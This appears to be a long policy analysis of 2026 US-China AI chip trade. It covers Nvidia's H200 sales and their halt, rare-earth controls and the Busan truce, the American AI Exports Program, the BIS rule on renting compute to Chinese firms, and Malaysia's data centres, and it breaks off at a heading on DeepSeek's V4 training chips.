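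The halt has several possible explanations and can't be attributed to Beijing alone. Nvidia had little reason to add to a stockpile of chips that Beijing would not admit. Washington had issued new export rules the day before the halt, and Congress was investigating how smuggled Nvidia chips reached China. Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier over personal conduct. On the day of the halt, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

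Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, after Trump intervened. The company's announcement dealt with Huang's leadership and national security, and Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) mentioned no change in sales to China. Huang publicly defended licensed sales in the days before a Senate hearing on December 3, but by December 4 there was still no report that shipments had resumed.

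Resuming them had become politically harder. Lawmakers from both parties objected to Huang's return and called for the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop legally exported chips from being diverted to China, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026).

### Whether the revenue matches the chips

Kress put sales of licensed Hopper products to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia hasn't published the number of chips or their price, but prices in China offer a rough guide. A university purchase on October 21 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000 at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about $112,000 per chip, including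 the rest of the server.

| Assumed price per chip | Chips that $2.4 billion would buy | Value of 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $112,000 (server quote) | 21,000 | $67 billion |
| $65,000 (university purchase) | 37,000 | $39 billion |
| $32,500 (half the university price) | 74,000 | $20 billion |

Nvidia probably received less than either Chinese price, because both include resellers' margins in a very tight market. The last row is a guess at how much less. On these assumptions, the revenue would correspond to between 20,000 and 75,000 chips, which fits well with reports that several companies received about 10,000 each. Some of those chips may have arrived just before the quarter began in late July.

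The $2.4 billion in revenue is far too little for a stockpile of 600,000 chips, since it would put the price of each at $4,000. Nvidia may still own most of them, or it may have sold them to intermediaries and recorded the revenue elsewhere. The stockpile figure may also be too high. It comes from two unnamed people, and if Kessler was right in July, nearly all of the chips must have reached Hong Kong in less than four months. The volume cap would also allow licensed exports on that scale only if at least 1.2 million H200s had gone to American customers. The evidence for deliveries to the mainland is much stronger than the evidence for the stockpile.

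### The argument over selling

Huang's main argument for selling to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Developers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips find it costly to switch. While they keep buying, Washington has something to withhold and Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers. Huang said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". In December, he argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

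Chinese dependence on Nvidia is most useful to Washington as a threat to cut off supply. Carrying out the threat would end the dependence, because Chinese developers would have no choice but to buy from Huawei. Buyers can also anticipate a cutoff. After the H20 went from legal to banned and back within a few months of 2025, a prudent Chinese company would want a second supplier even if it preferred Nvidia.

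Revenue is a weaker argument for now. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the same quarter, 110% more than a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up 2.2% of it. The company's August forecast had included no Chinese revenue from data centre processors. Makers of chips and memory have struggled to meet demand, so at least some of the capacity used to make the H200s could have served other customers. The 25% tariff would have raised about $600 million if Washington charged it on the full value of the sales. A fully open Chinese market would be worth far more, but Beijing has not offered one.

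Opponents of the sales object that they give Chinese developers more compute. How much more depends on the number of chips. An H200 can do roughly 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. On those assumptions, these are the times needed for a run the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for one at the 10²⁶ operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, and for one the size of xAI's Grok 4:

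| Number of H200s | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (Qwen3-Max) | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one company's reported deliveries) | 43 days | 10 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 (one company's US allowance) | 4 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported ceiling for all companies) | 2 days | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 600,000 (reported stockpile) | Under 1 day | 5 days | 3½ weeks |

No Chinese company would get all 600,000 chips, and linking even 100,000 into one working system is difficult. Still, the US licences allowed far more chips than Beijing let in. A company with 10,000 more chips can repeat China's largest training run of 2025 in six weeks, while one with its full allowance could match the largest American run of that year in five months, or try many more experiments before committing to a big run.

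Senators from both parties objected to the sales on military grounds. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits by endangering national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The licensing rule forbids military use, but enforcing that inside China depends heavily on the buyers' own screening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes selling China powerful chips or the machines that make them. Both he and Huang have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

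More licensed H200 chips would probably have added to China's compute rather than just replacing other supplies. Supporters of the sales can reply that Chinese companies have other sources. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, which US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Smuggled Blackwell servers and chips rented abroad add to the supply. But the asking price of an H200 server on the mainland roughly tripled in a year, which suggests that these sources fell well short of demand.

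### How Beijing's refusal changes the argument

Huang warned that American restrictions would give Huawei a protected market. In 2026 Beijing protected the market by limiting imports that Washington had approved. American licences can't keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips if their own government won't let them buy, and by August James judged that Chinese chips had already cornered the market. But Chinese companies' orders for RTX Pro cards and the prices they face for H200s show that they still want Nvidia's products. These companies have the dependence Huang describes, but it gives Washington less influence over a government willing to make them wait.

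Beijing's policy is reportedly to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. This gives Chinese chipmakers steady customers, which supporters of the H200 sales in Washington hoped to prevent, and puts American chips into training, the use that opponents of the sales worry about most.

Beijing's refusal, not American conditions, kept the large increase in compute that opponents feared from happening in 2026. The licences allowed perhaps ten times as many chips per company as the companies received. If the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as Reuters' sources believe, Beijing could quickly add a great deal of compute by approving imports, unless Washington or Nvidia blocked the deliveries first. Opponents can fairly argue that the policy is a poor one because its safety depends on Beijing's restraint.

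Huang's prediction about substitution remains untested. Testing it would require a period in which Chinese companies could buy H200s freely, to see whether they bought fewer Chinese chips. Beijing's limits prevented that even before Nvidia stopped shipping. Tencent's reported plan to move up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers doesn't test the prediction either, because both governments were restricting Tencent's choices when it considered the move.

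## Rare earths as leverage over chip rules

Three weeks before Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Beijing announced controls on rare earths that threatened chipmakers worldwide. After the meeting, each government suspended some of its export rules. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that dependence on Chinese minerals has made Washington reluctant to retaliate against China. Official documents support this argument for one American export rule, but the evidence that this dependence affected sales of advanced chips is weaker.

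### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are 17 metals. Most are not very scarce, but they occur mixed together in ores, and their similar chemical properties make them hard to separate. A refinery dissolves the ore and passes the solution through long rows of tanks, where a solvent takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbours. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metals, alloys and magnets. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A country that opens a mine without a refinery has to send the output elsewhere for refining, usually to China.

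The most important use of rare earths is in permanent magnets. Neodymium magnets are the strongest on the market, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them magnetic when hot. Motors with these magnets position the silicon wafer inside chipmaking machines, and data centres use hard drives and some cooling fans that contain them. Chipmakers also use rare earths in sputtering targets, blocks of metal that they bombard with ions to knock off atoms, which form a thin film on the wafer.

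The materials that Beijing chose to control are critical to advanced chipmaking, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. But a finished AI chip contains very little of them. A cutoff would probably hurt the makers of new machines and spare parts long before it affected data centres already running.

### The October 2025 controls

China had required licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, since April 2025. On October 9 its commerce ministry extended the controls to goods made abroad, in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). These were samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with terbium or dysprosium, parts containing either kind, and sputtering targets made with any of the seven elements. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export them to another country if any of these conditions applied:

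- The listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value of a foreign-made item.
- The manufacturer had used Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling.
- The item originally came from China.

The third condition applied at once, and the other two were due to take effect on December 1.

The 0.1% threshold would have let Beijing hold up motors and spare parts more easily than finished machines. A $5,000 motor would have needed a licence if it contained $5 worth of Chinese dysprosium, while a $200 million lithography machine would have had to contain $200,000 worth. The notice treated Taiwan as outside the mainland, so a Japanese company sending such a motor to TSMC would have needed Beijing's permission.

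The ministry would in principle refuse licences for military uses, and for companies on its control lists and any subsidiaries in which they held at least half the shares. It would decide case by case on exports for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. The same applied to exports for the equipment and materials used to make such chips, and for research on AI with potential military uses. Nearly all advanced AI chips fall within the 14-nanometre limit. The notice gave Chinese officials wide discretion over these exports without banning them.

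Geopolitechs found China's thresholds almost identical to those in American controls. That is roughly true for logic chips, but the American rule of 2022 covered flash memory from 128 layers, while China's threshold was 256. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs also pointed out that Chinese citizens and companies would need a licence to help foreign rare-earth mines, refineries or magnet plants, much as Americans need one to support advanced Chinese chip plants.

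Other notices issued that day covered five more rare earths, refining equipment, synthetic diamond and some battery materials.

### The truce reached in Busan

Nine days before the Chinese announcement, BIS tightened the rules for its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Listed companies had often been able to avoid this requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. Under the new Affiliates Rule, a company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they together hold at least 50% of it.

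According to Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, a firm becomes restricted if, for example, one listed company owns 35% of it and another owns 15%. If that firm owns half of a second company, the second company becomes restricted too, even though the listed owners' indirect stake in it is only 25%.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Busan deal lists only one American concession on export controls, a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Washington also cut one set of tariffs by ten percentage points, kept others on hold and suspended measures against Chinese shipping. China agreed to suspend the October controls, end its investigations of American chip companies and restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl. It also promised to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. The fact sheet does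 not mention sales of Nvidia's chips.

On November 7, 2025, China's commerce ministry suspended six of its October notices until November 10, 2026, in *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). The American suspension was to last until November 9, 2026.

The White House also announced that China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths and several other minerals to American users. It called this the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. But more than a year later, Global Rift reported that exporters of the seven rare earths still needed case-by-case licences.

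### The extensions of November 2026

Both governments extended their suspensions when they fell due, but only for two months.

| Measure | First suspension ended | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls | November 10, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | November 27, 2026 | January 27, 2027 |
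| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | Never suspended | Still in force |

BIS gave no reason for its decision and did not mention China in the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled in September that an extension was coming, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with Beijing, according to Kharon. On November 9, Beijing announced that it was extending its suspension of new rare-earth controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The same day, it extended a suspension of export restrictions on 16 American organisations, a move the commerce ministry linked to the eighth round of trade talks (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

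Within a week, on November 15, BIS tightened US chip controls by announcing limits on remote access to advanced chips in third countries, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). China's commerce ministry said this departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19 but reached no new agreement on rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

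Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspended export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony resume automatically on November 28. But on November 24 the ministry extended the suspension, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

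### Whether the leverage softened American chip policy

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that rare earths gave China leverage over US chip rules. The White House listed the suspension as part of a deal that also covered rare earths, and both governments later extended their measures to the same day. The rule affects chip policy because several major Chinese technology companies, including Huawei and SMIC, are on the Entity List.

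The concession was still limited, because the rule was only six weeks old when BIS suspended it. The deal mostly returned American policy to where it had been in September 2025, and advanced AI chips needed a licence for China with or without the rule. BIS expected 245 fewer licence applications in the first year of the suspension, according to PRIA's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*. That figure may understate the effect, since some exporters would have given up a sale rather than apply.

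Two events earlier in 2025 also suggest a link between rare earths and chip rules. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restrictions in early July, after trade talks that also covered rare earths. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that allowing Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip was part of the deal over rare-earth magnets. His statement is stronger evidence than timing alone, though officials may describe a decision as part of a bargain after making it for other reasons.

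For the more powerful H200, the evidence is mainly timing. Trump announced the sales in December, soon after Busan, but the Busan fact sheet does not mention them, and the licensing policy has no expiry date tied to Chinese minerals. Nvidia's lobbying could explain the decision just as well. JPMorganChase itself says that AI companies reinforced the change in American policy by arguing that export restrictions cost them revenue they needed to stay ahead. Lobbying explains the Affiliates Rule less well, because it would not produce matching deadlines in Washington and Beijing.

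Wider trade aims are harder to rule out, because the Busan deal covered so many subjects that nobody outside the talks can tell which concession was exchanged for which. Washington may have suspended the Affiliates Rule partly in return for soybean purchases or action on fentanyl. American courts have since struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers, as Xinhua's *国务院关税税则委员会发布公告调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施* (2026) noted. That may have made export rules more useful to Washington as something to trade. In the same announcement, Beijing said it might adjust its own tariffs in response to any American replacement tariffs. A tariff dispute could therefore end the truce even if chip policy stayed the same.

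The chip restrictions of 2026 suggest that China's leverage does not prevent Washington from tightening its rules. According to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), the remote-access rule followed a June move to close what the Commerce Department called regulatory loopholes in the chip industry, and Beijing objected to both. JPMorganChase published its assessment in May, before either move.

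Beijing has been cautious about using minerals to retaliate. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists export controls on drone parts and actions against American companies as Beijing's response in August to a series of American measures, but it lists none on rare earths. Beijing may be saving those for a more serious dispute, since restricting them would encourage other countries to find new suppliers. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero offered another explanation in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Garcia Herrero said officials in Beijing blame divisions within the US administration for the latest chip restrictions and therefore want to preserve their relationship with Trump.

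On this evidence, rare earths probably helped China win a pause in one American export rule and regain access to some products that Washington had recently restricted. They did not stop Washington from adding new chip controls during the truce.

### How soon other countries could refine more

China's leverage should weaken as other countries build refineries, but this will probably take years. New mines are easier to find than new refineries. The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, offered $565 million to Serra Verde, a Brazilian producer whose deposit contains dysprosium and neodymium. Serra Verde aims to produce 6,500 tonnes of rare-earth oxides a year by 2027, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce*, a page on a metals news site. Its output will do little to reduce dependence on China unless a refinery outside China can separate the oxides. The Australian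 company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, but Chinese refiners still work on a far larger scale.

Beijing could also slow competing refiners by restricting the equipment they need. One of the suspended notices, *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第56号* (2025), requires licences for exports of refining equipment, including centrifugal extractors, roasting kilns and tanks for separating the elements. While the suspension lasts, foreign companies can buy this equipment without a licence. If it ends in January 2027, new refineries may have to find other suppliers or wait for Beijing's approval. They will also need customers willing to keep buying from them when Chinese material is cheaper, and such customers are harder to find while a truce keeps Chinese exports flowing.

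## American chips in third countries

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that it would help to sell American AI abroad. The same day, it filed a rule to stop data centres outside China from renting large amounts of American computing power to Chinese companies without a licence. Washington wants other countries to build on American chips and models, but also wants to keep Chinese companies from using the best of those chips anywhere. These aims conflict in countries like Malaysia, whose data centres buy from Nvidia and have Chinese customers.

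### The American AI Exports Program

Trump signed an executive order on July 23, 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, telling the Commerce Department to organise full-stack exports. The department began taking proposals the following April, with the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). Companies had to form consortia, and each consortium had to offer a package with five layers:

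- AI chips and other hardware
- systems for moving and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and the systems around them
- applications for a particular industry or task

A foreign health ministry, for example, could buy servers, a model and software for reading X-rays from one consortium instead of negotiating with several suppliers. Each consortium also had to state in its proposal which markets it was targeting, what federal help it wanted and what American interest it would serve.

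If the department selects a package, US diplomats may lobby foreign governments for it, and officials may promote it at government events. The consortium may also get help applying for federal loans and priority when it needs an export licence. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026), the programme's rules make all federal help conditional, so selection does not itself provide a subsidy or an export licence.

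Consortia had submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times as many as the department had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff for this kind of work.

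According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), the 33 consortia chosen in November include one led by Armada, a San Francisco infrastructure company, and the business software company Salesforce is also on the list. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which replaced "artificial intelligence" in official American usage under another of Trump's executive orders. From November 30, companies could apply for help with specific sales that matched demand the government had identified abroad, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). The 33 packages are approved offers, and most of the work of finding buyers remains.

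*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The number of applications doesn't show whether this is happening, because a company has reason to seek free government support even for a sale it already expects to make. Sales in countries where American companies had previously struggled to compete on price would be better evidence that the programme is producing new deals. Beijing is courting many of those countries, partly through WAICO.

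Washington's largest recent deal is a poor test for the same reason. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar can afford the chips without American loans, but exporters have needed a licence to send them there since 2023, so the main thing Washington had to offer was permission to export them.

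### How the rules came to treat buying and renting differently

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) has, since November 17, 2023, required exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The requirement also covers companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay in the data centre and the customer receives only the results of the computation. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips without a US licence and rent them to a company in Beijing that could not have bought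 them itself.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the chips available for such rentals. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies, and set quotas for most other countries. It also put controls on the weights of certain AI models. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the quotas would apply to a wide range of mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them.

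In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies into a new section of the regulations, alongside the worldwide requirement that BIS would not enforce, so exporters asked whether BIS would still enforce the 2023 requirement. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the uncertainty by deciding that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the practical effect was small, since the GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything.

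BIS answered the exporters on May 31 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said that the 2023 licence requirement had applied throughout and that the non-enforcement policy covered only chips for companies without a Chinese parent. The guidance let "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using, until further notice, chips they already had, but did not define the term. It did not extend the licence requirement to renting.

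The November rule did. This is how the requirements have changed for chips in Malaysia:

| In force from | Chinese-owned company buys chips | Data centre rents chips to a Chinese company | Malaysian company buys chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| November 17, 2023 | Licence | Generally no licence | No licence |
| November 19, 2026 | Licence | Licence above a set amount of compute, except for recommender systems | Licence |

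### What counts as a "significant volume"

Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS controls the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a Chinese company, directly or indirectly. This applies to data centres everywhere, including those run by American companies. A data centre that takes on such a customer after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

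The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, the measure BIS also used in its H200 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which score about 36,000 each, also reach it, as do about three of its 72-chip GB300 racks.

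At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H200s would need 19 months for a training run the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 53 years for one the size of xAI's Grok 4. Training with lower-precision arithmetic might halve those times. The rule therefore covers operations far smaller than the clusters that train frontier models.

The limit is less severe for inference. A single server with eight H200s can run many large open-weight models, and 750 chips would fill more than 90 such servers. The rule also combines capacity only within one data centre or across "linked" ones, which share resources and work as one, so it restricts large training clusters more tightly than the total computing power a Chinese company can rent around the world.

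Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same threat. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which recommends videos on TikTok and also develops AI models. According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026), one of ByteDance's Singapore subsidiaries gained access to the chips in a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale. Those chips come to at least 72 million on BIS's measure, six times the threshold. Nscale would need a licence to keep providing them for training a language model but not for recommending videos, although the same chips can do both.

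Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat works because data centres have to keep buying newer chips to compete. Morrison Foerster's lawyers considered some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them.

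BIS will review rental applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Chinese companies face when they buy chips for their own operations abroad. As of early December, it was too soon to tell how many rentals BIS would approve. If it approves many, the November rule will mainly help BIS find out who uses the chips, but if it refuses most of them, Chinese companies will lose a large source of compute.

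Licensing decisions may depend on which side prevails in a dispute within the administration. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that officials were divided over how to regulate foreign sales of Nvidia's chips. When BIS announced the rule, it described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a rule that the Commerce Department has to enforce.

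The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. To enforce a quota, officials have to count the chips sent to each country. The new approach lets the US government leave most countries without quotas, but enforcing it requires knowing who is using the chips, and only data centres and their customers have that information.

### Megaspeed and the problem of knowing the customer

Megaspeed runs data centres in Southeast Asia and has been one of Nvidia's larger customers in the region. By October 2025 the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese companies get around US export controls, and Singapore police had opened their own inquiry. Megaspeed said it complied with the law. Nvidia said it had looked into the matter and found no reason to think anyone had diverted its chips.

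The case drew far more attention in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The former executive reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals between the two companies, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Later that month, reports emerged of a GB300 rack at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample. Voltgrid News (2026), in *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, could not confirm how the rack had reached China.

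None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law. Gigabyte's statement, if accurate, shows that a restricted server left Malaysia for China, but not who sent it or whether Megaspeed knew. It also concerns only one rack, so it is weak evidence about $12 billion worth of equipment.

Investigators have to separate three questions. The first is whether chips physically went to China without a licence, which would have been illegal throughout. The second is whether Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies, which was generally legal before November 2026. The third is who ultimately controls Megaspeed, because selling to it has required a licence since 2023 if its parent is Chinese. Press accounts disagree on its nationality. Johnson calls it a Chinese company, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes it as based in Singapore.

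BIS leaves much of the checking to sellers and data centres, which must examine their customers' direct and indirect owners. Sellers have a conflict of interest, since a strict check can lose them a sale. Even so, Nvidia had begun to tighten its own conditions shortly before the rule, reportedly telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so Nscale would have failed that test if Nvidia counted the subsidiary as Chinese. After BIS published the rule, Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

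Nvidia plans to check the location of chips at non-American cloud companies. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cited an estimate by the research centre CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not southern Malaysia from Singapore. Location checks could help detect smuggling, but they can't show who is renting a chip that has never moved.

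### Malaysia's data centres and their customers

Malaysia's data centre industry grew quickly after Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the electricity they used. Singapore began approving some again in 2022, but by then developers were building across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, where land and power were cheaper. In May 2024 the American companies Microsoft and Google announced investments in Malaysia of about $2 billion each. In June the Malaysian government said the Chinese company ByteDance planned to spend about the same amount on an AI hub there.

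Until November, Chinese companies could use Malaysian data centres to rent chips they couldn't buy. They also use them because, like any cloud company, they need servers near their users in Southeast Asia. The November rule treats both uses the same, except that it exempts recommender systems. A Chinese company that serves a chatbot to Malaysian users from more than about 750 H200s in one data centre now needs its host to have a licence.

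The rule does not depend on where a model comes from. A Malaysian company can download Alibaba's Qwen and run it on American chips for Malaysian customers without triggering the limits on remote access, because it is not providing compute to a Chinese company. The rule could hold back Chinese AI services abroad while leaving Chinese open-weight models free to spread. This is awkward for an administration that wants to sell the full stack, since foreign buyers can use American chips without American models.

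Malaysia had already tried to reassure Washington. In early July 2025, the press reported that the Trump administration was drafting limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. On July 14, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, would need a permit and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The requirement addressed smuggling but did not restrict Chinese companies from renting chips inside Malaysia, which American law still allowed and which earned money for Malaysian data centres.

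Despite these efforts, BIS named Malaysia in the November rule, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as a country with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five, even for a buyer with no Chinese customers. BIS also threatened further measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

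American-owned companies in the five countries don't need that licence if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Johor more easily than a local company such as YTL, which has worked with Nvidia on a data centre there. The difference makes sense as a way to limit smuggling, because Washington has more power over American companies. But it favours American data centre owners over Malaysian ones, which may not appeal to a government that wants AI infrastructure under its own control.

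The same change makes the American AI Exports Program more useful in Malaysia. Priority in licensing made little difference when Malaysian companies didn't need a licence. Now a buyer may get chips sooner by going through one of the 33 consortia, if the department keeps its promise of faster review. Washington could use this to bring Malaysian companies into the American stack, but a buyer who joins to avoid a delay Washington created may not stay for long.

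Malaysia also wants to design chips. In 2025 it agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training. Under existing American rules, a manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence, and Malaysia now appears to be one.

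In 2025, Malaysia briefly seemed to be considering replacing American chips with Chinese ones. On May 19, its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, presented this as proof that Chinese companies would fill the market if Washington restricted American exports. Within a day or so, Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The trade ministry later described the project as a private one.

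The episode is weak evidence for Sacks's argument. No sale was confirmed, and 3,000 chips would have been a small project for Johor's data centres. American pressure probably contributed to the withdrawal, because BIS had warned only six days before the announcement about the legal risks of using Ascend chips anywhere in the world. But Malaysia's government never explained the withdrawal. Huawei was also struggling to make enough chips for customers in China, so it could hardly have replaced Nvidia in Malaysia at the time.

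Malaysia has good reasons not to choose a side. The United States supplies Malaysia's best chips and buys many of its electronics exports, while Chinese customers help pay for its data centres. Malaysia also has to decide how much electricity and water to give an industry that employs few people once construction is over. Losing Chinese tenants would make some projects unprofitable but free power for others, and American cloud companies might take over the space. Malaysia has a stronger bargaining position if Chinese suppliers remain a credible alternative, even if it rarely buys from them, so its government has a reason to keep talking to Huawei while enforcing permits for Nvidia's chips.

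## DeepSeek on Huawei chips

DeepSeek reported in December 2026 that Huawei's chips were handling a large amount of live traffic for one of its models. DeepSeek's V4 family of models is a good test of whether restrictions on Nvidia's chips have produced a working Chinese substitute. Huawei's chips can evidently run these models for users, but the models were probably trained mostly on Nvidia's chips.

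### Which chips trained V4

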